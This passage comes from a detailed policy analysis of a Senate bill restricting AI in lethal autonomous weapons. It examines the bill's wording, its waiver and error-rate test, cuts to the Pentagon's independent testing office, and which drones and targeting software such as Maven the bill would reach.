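The word "other" in the compliance rule is also ambiguous. It most naturally covers every use of AI in autonomous weapons that the ban does not prohibit. Under that reading, a drone that killed with enough human judgment and supervision would also have to follow the directive's rules on testing, training and senior review. If "other" meant only uses that involve no lethal force, the law would require an autonomous jammer to follow the directive but not a drone that kills people, which Slotkin can hardly have intended.

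The compliance rule also fills some gaps in the bill. Just Security finds that, of the Senate proposals it compares, only Slotkin's does not try to ensure that the people using AI understand it. The bill has no training rule of its own, but the compliance rule would apply the directive's training rule to autonomous weapons.

The military employs lethal force when it uses a weapon, so the ban would not stop the Army from developing, buying or testing a drone designed to kill without any supervision. It would apply only once someone sent the drone to fight. The press release therefore does not describe the ban very well when it claims that the bill's safeguards would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", from development and testing to monitoring after deployment. That claim comes at the end of a paragraph on nuclear weapons but seems to refer to all three of the bill's limits.

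Subsection (c), on waivers, suggests that the clause restricts more than the use of lethal force. It requires the defense secretary to notify Congress after issuing a waiver "for formal development" of a weapon or for fielding one. If the clause restricted only use, a weapon still in development would not need a waiver.

The bill may include these stages because a waiver can also lift the compliance rule. It lets the secretary waive the "prohibitions" in the lethal-force clause, and the plural suggests that the compliance rule is one of them. The directive requires senior approval before formal development, so a service that wanted to begin without it would need a waiver at that stage. This explanation fits the text better than the possibility that the drafters copied the stages from the directive's senior review without noticing the mismatch. However, a duty to be "consistent with" a policy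 is an odd thing to call a prohibition.

If that reading is right, the directive, rather than the ban, makes the lifecycle claim largely true. The directive covers design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and use, and provides for monitoring afterward. The bill itself mentions monitoring only in the list of what a waiver notice must describe. But the compliance rule covers "uses" of AI in autonomous weapons, and a contractor could argue that designing a weapon does not yet use AI in one.

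### Whether it is a ban at all

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who has written a book on automated warfare, said it was "misleading" to suggest that such legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* quotes him while discussing a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. He objected that an under secretary such as Emil Michael could approve "high consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting. His objection does not apply well to fully autonomous weapons under either bill, because Slotkin's clause gives no under secretary that power and Gillibrand's bill would require a joint resolution of Congress before the department could use them.

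Slotkin's bill does not define "appropriate", which González separately criticized as a "loophole that's likely to render the proposed legislation meaningless". Just Security found that no Senate bill comprehensively defines meaningful human control, and that the proposals don't specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said that "appropriate human judgment" is open to interpretation, and that the argument for building checks into a weapon's design complicates the matter further.

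The clause's standard of "appropriate" judgment is flexible, but it would be meaningless only if any amount of judgment could count as appropriate. Flexible standards can be binding. Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, although no statute lists every careless thing a driver might do. The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians, and "feasible" is no more precise than "appropriate". Such words leave many cases open to argument, but not all. A commander who sent a drone into a crowded town with no idea what its software would attack could not plausibly claim to have used appropriate judgment, even as the Pentagon explains the term.

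People injured by drivers can sue, and courts have worked out over many cases what reasonable care means. Slotkin's bill, by contrast, gives no one a right to sue, sets no penalty, and requires a report to Congress only if the secretary issues a waiver. Courts also seldom review decisions made in combat, so the department's own lawyers would usually decide what was appropriate, and they would not have to publish their reasoning. González also asked what penalties military personnel would face for violations, adding that a law enforced by reprimands would have little point.

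Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, viewed the bills more favorably and called their exceptions "very strict". This addresses criticism of the waiver but not González's point about the undefined standard. Klare also conceded that a determined Pentagon would always manage to evade Congress.

### A strict and a loose reading

The ban has two plausible readings. On a strict reading, an autonomous weapon may kill only if a person has made an informed decision to use it and someone can watch it and stop it. On a loose reading, an informed decision to launch the weapon within set limits can be enough. The table applies both readings to the tank-hunting drone and compares them with a rule that a person must authorize every target.

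| How the drone attacks | Authorization of every target | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator selects the tank | Allowed | Outside the ban, because the drone is semi-autonomous | Outside the ban, for the same reason |
| The software selects the tank while an operator watches and can stop the attack | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| The software selects the tank and nobody can stop it, but the commander understood the drone and set limits | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed |
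| Nobody can stop it, and the commander did not understand what it would attack | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The best argument for the strict reading is that Slotkin added "supervision" to the directive's phrase, presumably to require something more. The waiver also supports this reading. If a well-informed order to launch were always enough, the department would have little reason to ask for an exception, since it could make sure its commanders were well informed. The waiver is weaker evidence if the secretary can also use it to set aside the directive's senior review, because it would then have a purpose on either reading.

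More of the text supports the loose reading. "Appropriate levels" is a flexible phrase the Pentagon already uses, and courts often assume that when Congress borrows an established term, it also adopts the accepted meaning. The compliance rule cites a directive that lets senior officials approve lethal weapons that nobody supervises after launch, and nothing in the bill appears to reject that part of the directive. Senator Elissa Slotkin's public comments also fit this reading. Her office wrote of humans setting the "left and right parameters" of lethal force, and she told NOTUS that the limits should be "reasonable and not overly dictatorial".

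The Pentagon would interpret the clause first and would probably choose the loose reading, which would let it keep the most weapons. It would still have to explain what supervision means for a missile that nobody can call back.

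## How the Secretary of Defense could waive the limit

Subsection (c) of Slotkin's bill lets the secretary of defense waive the lethal-force clause for a particular weapon. The Pentagon could use a waiver for a missile that nobody can call back, instead of arguing about what "supervision" means. The bill's limits on nuclear launch and domestic surveillance have no waiver.

### Who decides, and for how long

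Under the U.S. Senate text, the secretary must act "without delegation", so neither the deputy secretary nor a commander in the field could grant a waiver. One Cabinet official would be responsible for every exception, which suits a bill meant to keep people accountable for lethal force. But a unit that wanted a waiver during a battle would have to wait for the secretary.

Each waiver covers "a system", which the bill does not define. The term could mean one model of drone or a network of drones, sensors and command software. A waiver for a network would exempt many weapons at once, but the secretary would have to vouch for the whole network's error rate.

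A waiver lasts up to a year, and the secretary can renew it for up to a year at a time, with no cap on the number of renewals. Each renewal requires the same certification as the original waiver, so the secretary would have to state again that the circumstances were extraordinary and that the weapon passed the error test. It would be hard to defend calling the circumstances extraordinary after ten renewals, but the bill gives nobody the power to reject the secretary's claim.

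### What the secretary must certify

The secretary must submit a written certification to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. In it, the secretary must state that "extraordinary circumstances" involving US national security "require" a waiver. The secretary must also state that the weapon is no more likely than trained people doing the same job to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent".

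The bill does not define "extraordinary." A major war would surely qualify, and a secretary might argue that a rival's deployment of similar weapons would too. The word "require" should narrow the exception, because the department does not need a waiver if a compliant weapon could do the job. Responsible Statecraft writes that the secretary would have to "demonstrate" the extraordinary circumstances, but a certification is a signed statement that nobody outside the department has to find convincing.

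### What Congress would learn

The secretary must notify Congress within five days of issuing a waiver for a weapon's formal development or for its fielding. The notice follows the decision, so the military could use a weapon for several days before Congress heard about it. The notice must include the certification and the following information:

- the reason for the waiver and how long the secretary expects it to last;
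- a description of the weapon, with the time and area in which the military intends to use it;
- assessments of its performance under realistic conditions;
- the training, doctrine and tactics that go with it;
- measures to limit the likelihood and consequences of failures and unintended engagements;
- procedures for turning its functions on and off, and for monitoring it after deployment;
- test results that compare its errors with those of trained people.

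Much of this list closely follows the findings that senior officials must make under the Department of Defense directive before fielding a weapon. However, the directive calls for assessments under realistic conditions "including possible adversary actions", while the bill refers only to "realistic conditions". This omission makes it easier to submit results from tests against targets that did not jam, hide or use decoys, although any realistic test surely includes an enemy who fights back.

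The required test results must show that the weapon is no more likely than trained people to misidentify a target, take an unintended action or produce a result the commander did not intend. The secretary certifies only the last of these three points.

To waive the limit for a weapon that is not yet in formal development, the secretary would need operational test results before engineers had finished designing it. The directive requires only test plans at that stage. A military service could test a prototype and argue that the results apply to the finished weapon. But read literally, the bill would make development waivers almost impossible to get, which the drafters probably did not intend.

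Another notice is due within five days of any substantial change that would require a new senior review under the directive, such as new algorithms or targets. The bill does not state whether the old waiver still covers the changed weapon. Since the notice must include the certification, the secretary would presumably have to certify the new version, but by then the military might already be using it.

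Notices must be unclassified but can include a classified annex if the secretary thinks one is necessary. The error figures would probably go in the annex, because an enemy who knew when the drone fails could exploit that. The bill does not require anyone to publish the unclassified part.

Congress does not vote on waivers. To stop one, it would have to cut off money for the weapon or pass another law, which the president could veto. The notice is still useful because members need to know about a waiver before they can question it.

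### Whether a waiver would also lift the directive

The plural "prohibitions" suggests that the secretary can waive the compliance rule as well as the ban. If so, a waiver would suspend the legal duty to follow Directive 3000.09, but the directive would still bind the department as internal policy. The tank-hunting drone would still need senior review, testing and trained operators unless the department's leaders set those requirements aside too, as they can today.

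If a waiver lifts only the ban, the law would still require a design that lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the drone, even though the waiver would excuse them from exercising it.

### What counts as an error

A drone can do exactly what its commander intended and still kill unlawfully, as when a commander orders it to attack a village of civilians. A strike can also match the commander's intent and be a mistake. If faulty intelligence identifies a school as a barracks and the commander sends a drone to destroy it, the drone has made no error under the bill's test, because it hit the building the commander chose.

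On the other hand, some unintended results do no harm to civilians. The drone might fly past a tank it should have attacked, or it might strike an inflatable decoy. Both would seem to count as errors.

The directive's closest term is "unintended engagement". Unlike the bill's error test, it takes account of the law of war, but it leaves out missed targets. A waiver would not suspend the law of war, so an unlawful attack would remain unlawful, though it might not be counted in the error rate.

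Fewer strikes also count as errors when orders are vague. If a commander orders a drone to destroy tanks, hitting a supply truck is an error, but it may not be if the order is to stop enemy vehicles in general.

The test counts all errors equally. Suppose trained operators make 20 errors in 1,000 engagements, missing 18 tanks and striking two civilian cars. A drone that missed two tanks and struck 18 civilian cars would have the same 2% error rate, and the secretary could certify it. The directive requires the services to minimize the "probability and consequences" of failures, but the bill mentions consequences only in the list of what a notice must describe.

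The bill also doesn't specify what to divide the errors by. If a valley contains ten tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, and a drone's software recognizes every tank but mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks, the drone will attack 15 vehicles, five of them civilian. Its error rate is about 1% of the vehicles it examined, but a third of the vehicles it attacked. A department that wanted to pass the test would prefer the lower figure.

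### Finding a human to compare

The bill's standard for the weapon is the "documented error rate of trained human operators" who do a comparable job in comparable conditions. It cites no such rate and does not name anyone to establish one. If nobody has documented a rate, the secretary has no basis for certifying that the weapon meets the standard. Records of friendly fire or civilian deaths would not be enough, because they count mistakes that somebody noticed but not the engagements in which nothing went wrong. A usable rate requires both counts, for the same kind of target, sensor, weather and time pressure.

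The Pentagon could run its own trials with human operators, but the choice of operators would affect the result. Crews at the end of an 18-hour shift make more mistakes than rested ones, and a higher human error rate makes the test easier for the weapon to pass. Both conditions occur in war, so either could be a fair comparison for some missions.

For some jobs, comparing a weapon with a human operator reveals little. A person aiming a gun by hand at a salvo of incoming missiles would miss so many that almost any automatic defense would do better. A drone that searches for tanks beyond radio range has no exact human equivalent, because no operator can receive its video there. The department would have to compare it with people who watched recorded video or flew a similar drone over a working radio link.

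Human and machine errors can also be hard to separate. If a Patriot crew shoots down a friendly aircraft because the software has labeled it a missile, the mistake could count against the crew or the machine. A test that compares human error with machine error has to assign the mistake to one or the other. The directive avoids this problem because its definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines.

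### How many trials would be enough

Suppose the department has settled these questions and found that trained operators err in 2% of engagements. A drone that also errs 2% of the time has a 98% chance of getting any one trial right. Its chance of getting *n* independent trials right in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the drone errs less often than people need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

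0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

The drone must therefore complete 149 trials without an error. Showing that a machine is at least as good as people takes more testing when people make fewer errors. If operators err in only 0.5% of engagements, for example, the same calculation with 0.995 in place of 0.98 gives 598 trials.

A single error in 149 trials would reduce the testers' confidence from 95% to about 80%, even though the observed error rate would be only 0.7%. This is because a drone with a true error rate of 2% would make no more than one error in 149 trials about 20% of the time. A test that allowed one error would need 236 trials to give 95% confidence, or 947 if the human error rate were 0.5%.

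The bill sets no confidence level for comparing a weapon's error rate with the human rate. If a drone made one error in 50 trials, a secretary could certify that its 2% error rate does not exceed the human rate. But a drone with a true error rate of 5% would make at most one error in 28% of such tests. The bill requires results that "demonstrate" the comparison, which suggests that a low error rate that could be due to chance is not enough, but it leaves the department to decide how much proof is needed.

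Setting the level too high can cause testers to reject drones that are more reliable than human operators. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5% errs a quarter as often as operators who err 2% of the time, but a rule that allowed no errors in 149 trials would reject it about 53% of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few errors, but that costs more.

The human error rate is also an estimate. If operators made two errors in 100 trials, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Comparing the drone with the 2% figure treats that figure as exact, but the real standard could be much easier or harder for the drone to meet.

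The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Flying the drone past the same parked tank 149 times in the same light would be closer to one trial than 149. Simulations can supply thousands of varied scenes cheaply, and the directive requires testers to use them whenever feasible to check software changes. But a simulator can test the drone only on situations that the simulator's programmers thought to include.

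Even a well-run test measures the error rate only under the test conditions. Software that has learned to recognize tanks in open desert may do much worse when snow or netting covers them, and 149 perfect trials in the desert would not reveal this. An enemy will look for such weaknesses and create the conditions that expose them, so a weapon's error rate can rise during a war even if the weapon doesn't change. This is a good reason for the directive's rule that the services monitor weapons after fielding and retest them when their surroundings change. Slotkin's bill requires a description of the monitoring, but it does not require a new certification if the monitoring finds more errors than the tests did.

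Retraining the software raises a similar problem, since the old trials tested a different version. If the Army updated the drone's software every month to keep up with changes in enemy camouflage, it might never finish 598 trials on one version before replacing it.

### The office that checks the tests

The bill does not specify who must run or check the tests. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of the checking. The Director's office sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. Congress created the office in 1983 to get independent assessments of new weapons. That independence would be valuable here because the services that test a weapon usually also want to buy it.

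On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He argued that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported. Former defense officials told the magazine that the cuts might get weapons into service faster but could remove an important independent check.

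The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). It reported that the testing office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programs the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

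Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth about these findings on 12 August. In the letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they quoted the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". They added that only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a faster acquisition track were on the independent testing office's oversight list in February 2026. The auditors reported concerns that the services might be using that track and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing. The directive requires testing on every track, but the independent office might never review a drone on the faster one.

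The office's funding has not yet fallen as far as its staffing. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the office received $336.1 million for fiscal 2026, and the department requested $112.4 million for fiscal 2027, a cut of two-thirds. A June draft bill from the House Appropriations Committee (2026) would provide $127.4 million, $15 million more than the request but still 62% below the 2026 level.

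Congress has not enacted either figure. It passed a stopgap measure that froze Pentagon spending levels through 11 December (Hadley, 2026: *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its funding bills on 16 November. The Senate's draft NDAA, as Liang reported, would put the office in charge of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, a job that would be difficult to do well with a third of the money.

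The cuts also affect how far a certification can be trusted. In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties, and the next request was for a third as much. The two lawmakers argue that the department is not meeting this obligation, but they could do little more than write a letter. A doubtful waiver certification might likewise prompt little more than a letter from lawmakers.

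Outsiders would also have less public information to check it against. By 31 July the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

### Comparing the waiver with the directive's

The directive has its own waiver, for "urgent military need". Since December 2025, the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance* has required the department to report each use of that waiver to the defense committees, including the reason, the weapon and the duration.

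| | Waiver in Slotkin's bill | Waiver in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The secretary alone | The deputy secretary, if any one of four senior officials asks |
| Reason | Extraordinary national security circumstances | Urgent military need |
| Error test | No more errors than trained people | None |
| Length | Up to a year, renewable | No stated limit |
| Notice to Congress | Within five days | Within 30 days |
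| What it lifts | The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment and supervision, and probably the legal duty to follow the directive | The two senior reviews |

The bill's waiver is harder to get than the directive's, but the directive's waiver excuses less, because the duties to test the drone and train its operators still apply. The directive is also stricter about modified weapons. It normally requires a substantially altered drone to pass senior review again, while the bill requires only a notice after the change.

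The department might be able to use the easier waiver even if the bill became law. The bill requires weapons to be consistent with the directive, which allows the deputy secretary to waive senior review. A drone that skipped review with the deputy's permission would arguably still be consistent with the directive. The Army would then not need to prove an error rate to the secretary unless it also wanted to use the drone without appropriate judgment or supervision.

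Even then, the department might not ask the secretary for a waiver. Asking would amount to admitting that the weapon would kill without appropriate human judgment or supervision, and the secretary would have to report the waiver to Congress. The department's lawyers could avoid both the admission and the 149 trials by concluding that the commander's launch order already involved enough human judgment and supervision.

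## Which weapons and targeting software the clause would reach

Whether a launch order counts as human authorization matters a lot for some weapons and hardly at all for others. The table applies the strict and loose readings of the ban to several weapons and one hypothetical attack, assuming that each involves AI and lethal force. The Altius, Harpy and V2U are *loitering munitions*, drones that circle while they search for a target and then dive onto it. The Harpy is Israeli and the V2U is Russian, so they stand in for weapons the Pentagon might buy or build.

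| Weapon | Who selects the target | When a person acts | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun or Patriot battery in automatic mode | Software | Before the attack, by turning on automatic mode, and during it, by stopping the weapon if necessary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Altius, with an operator approving each strike | The operator, from what the software finds | Just before each strike | Outside the ban if the drone counts as semi-autonomous, otherwise allowed | The same |
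| Harpy or V2U | Software | At launch | Prohibited | Allowed if the commander understood the weapon and set limits |
| Swarm sent against tanks that scatter | The commander selects the formation, and software finds the scattered tanks | At launch | Outside the ban if the tanks are still one group, otherwise prohibited | Outside the ban, or allowed within limits |

### Guns and missiles that defend against attack

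The Phalanx is the easiest case, because the sailor who switches the gun to automatic can also stop it. That should be enough human judgment and supervision even under the strict reading. The ban might not apply anyway, because nobody is aboard an incoming missile and the gun's software may be too simple to count as AI.

A Patriot battery can also shoot down crewed aircraft, which is lethal force. The battery is semi-autonomous when its crew must approve each launch, and operator-supervised when the crew lets it fire automatically. On the strict reading, a crew that left it in automatic mode and walked away from the console would break the law. Slotkin's bill, unlike some rival bills, does not expressly exempt missile defenses.

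### Drones that circle and search

Anduril, a US defense company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones. According to Tan, they can recognize and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator decides whether to attack or abort.

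Used that way, the Altius operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. If it counts as one, neither rule in the clause would cover it, because both apply only to autonomous weapons. An operator could then approve a strike after barely glancing at the screen without violating the clause, though the law of war and Pentagon policy would still apply.

The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars without further approval once people have decided where and when to launch it. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The clause might not cover a weapon this old if its software is too simple to count as AI.

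Russia's V2U drone can reportedly use AI to recognize, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control. Ukrainian intelligence dates its deployment to February 2025. If the United States sent out a similar drone, nobody could supervise the attack, so the Pentagon would need a waiver under the strict reading of the clause. Under the loose reading, a commander could use the drone without a waiver if they knew what it could recognize and confined it to a suitable area.

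The V2U's degree of independence is uncertain. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the drone "fully autonomous" but also concludes that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy throughout a mission, although Russia has come closest.

### The same drone in either category

Tan argues that a weapon is autonomous partly because a military chooses to let it act alone. He treats a weapon as fully autonomous if it is both able and authorized to select and attack targets without a person. On that view, an order requiring operators to approve every strike would take the Altius outside the clause, and a different order could bring it back in.

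The directive's wording, however, suggests that an Altius with an autonomous mode would count as autonomous even while an operator approved every strike. The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they "can" do, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no autonomous mode. On this reading, the compliance rule would require senior review, and the ban would cover an operator who approved strikes carelessly. This reading seems better, because otherwise the department could avoid the law by changing a setting.

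It can be hard to establish afterward whether a drone was acting autonomously. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. But a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM disputes.

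A weapon operating without a data link may still be semi-autonomous. For example, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a target that the operator had selected before the link failed. Investigators would need records showing who selected the target and when.

### A tank formation that scatters

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Tan tests the term with a hypothetical in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

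The definition does not settle whether the swarm may search for the tanks after their formation breaks up. If the target group is the set of tanks the commander chose, wherever they go, the swarm is still semi-autonomous and the clause does not apply. If the target group is the formation, that group no longer exists, so the software is choosing individual tanks and the swarm is autonomous. The compliance rule would then require a senior review that the brigade's swarm may never have had. On the strict reading, the attack would also be illegal unless someone could watch it and stop it.

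Treating the scattered tanks as the same group makes sense only if the drones can tell them apart from other tanks. If the tanks moved off at 30 km/h as soon as the aircraft saw them, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometers that might also contain other units' tanks. If the drones strike any tank they find, they are attacking a type of target within an area, just as the tank-hunting drone does in its valley. Under the 2023 directive, a developer cannot call that a specific group.

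The commander's judgment may also be out of date. An attack that was reasonable when the tanks were in open country could kill civilians if some of the tanks are now hidden in a village. Tan finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then violated the law of war.

The brigade could plan for this by programming the drones to turn back or ask for new orders if the formation broke up, though jamming might block the request. Or the commander could decide in advance to attack any tank within a defined area, after checking for civilians, and treat the swarm as autonomous from the start. The Pentagon could make such planning easier by explaining how far a group can spread out and how long an operator's selection remains valid.

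### Software that proposes targets

The largest gap in the clause concerns software that does not fire weapons. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets for people to approve. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Maven is in use at every US combatant command, each of which covers a region or a particular kind of mission. In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it more stable funding.

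During the war with Iran that began on 28 February, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to attack them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The number of proposals can be large. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models such as Claude, and 5,000 afterward, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on it (GZERO Media (2026)). The higher rate is one target every 17 seconds, although processing a target is not the same as attacking it. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps have used Maven to do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003.

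Maven would not normally count as an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each target and a separate system attacks it. For example, Maven might propose a building, which an officer approves and a crew then attacks with a guided missile. The missile attacks only what the officer selected, so it is at most semi-autonomous. Neither rule in the clause would apply, even if the officer gave the decision little thought.

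Slotkin could have covered targeting software that is not part of a weapon. Her bill's limit on domestic surveillance restricts the use of AI for "targeting" people in the United States, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. The lethal-force clause has no equivalent restriction for people abroad. According to CNN, existing law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they can use AI in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

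### Whether to treat the software as a weapon

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that the Pentagon extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to include any AI agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands one. They argue that this follows from the directive's focus on the operator's role. If command software chose a tank and ordered the nearest drone to destroy it, a review of the drone alone would not cover the software that chose the target.

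The new definition might not change much. A "weapon system" could already include both the drone and the software that commands it. Maven would remain outside the new definition as long as a person approves each of its targets, because it would not be engaging them without human intervention.

Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This test is much broader and would cover Maven, but it might also cover software that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. Bondar and Mande do not choose between the two tests, which would produce very different policies.

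Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues for treating targeting software as an aid. Analysts check the intelligence, lawyers review the proposed attack, and an Army manual gives commanders the final approval. These steps let people reject a target, but they don't ensure that those people know enough about how the software chose it to decide well.

A more practical objection is that the directive's procedures suit weapons better than planning software. A substantial change in targets requires another senior review, and Maven's targets may change every day in a war. Officials would therefore have to approve Maven for very broad uses or review it constantly.

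The House's draft defense bill would nevertheless extend the directive to planning and targeting software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said the military now asks AI to choose suitable weapons and plan how to use them, work that once involved many specialists who could check one another. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told the magazine that such software "begs for legislative oversight". But he worried that unnecessary controls might cause missed opportunities, and that officials might be slow to loosen them as the technology improved.

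A separate rule for targeting software would probably work better than calling the software a weapon. It could require tests of how often the software's proposals are wrong and set a minimum time for checking them. If the Pentagon adopted the CSIS definition instead, Slotkin's compliance rule would still refer to the January 2023 directive, so the new definition would not automatically become part of the law.

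### A reported change in targeting doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to an account of that report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a person starts each action under existing procedures, but under the new doctrine AI could start some steps with human supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

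A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. A Joint Chiefs of Staff representative said the revision had been under way for several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

Whether the clause applies depends on which steps AI may start. If software began tracking a truck on its own but a person still had to approve an attack, the clause would not apply. If the software ordered a drone to attack unless a person objected, the two together would fit the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the ban would apply. In comments to the news site Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, similarly distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling the kill chain".

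Newer tools may make that distinction harder to apply. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one based on AI agents, programs that can carry out several steps by themselves. A commander who chooses among its options is still selecting the target. But if the agents also prepared the attack and sent out the drones, the commander might only have to click once.

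### What the United States is building

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal 2027, CSIS reports, it requested roughly $54 billion for the group, about 240 times as much. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and similar systems in 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The programs also include machines that depend more heavily on people, so these figures do not show how much would go to autonomous weapons as the directive defines them.

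On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each armed service would set up a component of it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

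The new command needs legislation, but the Pentagon is already planning for it. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for the department to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. According to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Slotkin's bill would bar him from delegating the power to waive the lethal-force clause, so the commander would have to ask him for each waiver.

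It is unclear whether the United States already fields offensive weapons that choose their own targets. Tan knows of no reports that it does and no direct Pentagon statement that it does not. He also reads the directive as not currently authorizing such weapons, which overstates the restriction if he means that the directive forbids them.

Official assurances do not settle which weapons the clause would reach. A Pentagon official told CNN that, under the 2023 directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive does not require this. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions". He could say the same of a drone that chose which tank to attack, if he regarded a person's decision to launch it as the lethal one.

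At least one project might lead to an offensive autonomous weapon. Tan names Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Manson described a secret program to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons.

### Jamming, speed and rivals' weapons

The main military objection is that waiting for a person can make a weapon slow or useless. Bondar and Mande call the link to an operator the critical weakness of today's drones. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut that link, and most drones then drift off course or fall. Operators are also scarce. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions in Ukraine, and one small-drone strike can require three to six people.

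General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expects American forces to be "hunted by autonomous systems, jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time" (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general who helped lead Army Futures Command, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement.

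The clause would hardly affect defenses against incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx, where the need for speed is the best argument for letting software fire. Jamming is less of a problem once an operator has selected the target. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could then adjust their course and complete the attack even if they lost the signal.

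The objection is much stronger for a drone that has to search for targets where no radio signal can reach it. On the strict reading, the drone would have to break off when it lost its link, so an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. The loose reading would let it continue within limits set by a well-informed commander. This reading fits the longstanding US preference for flexible levels of human judgment, which the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* contrasts with "rigid new standards".

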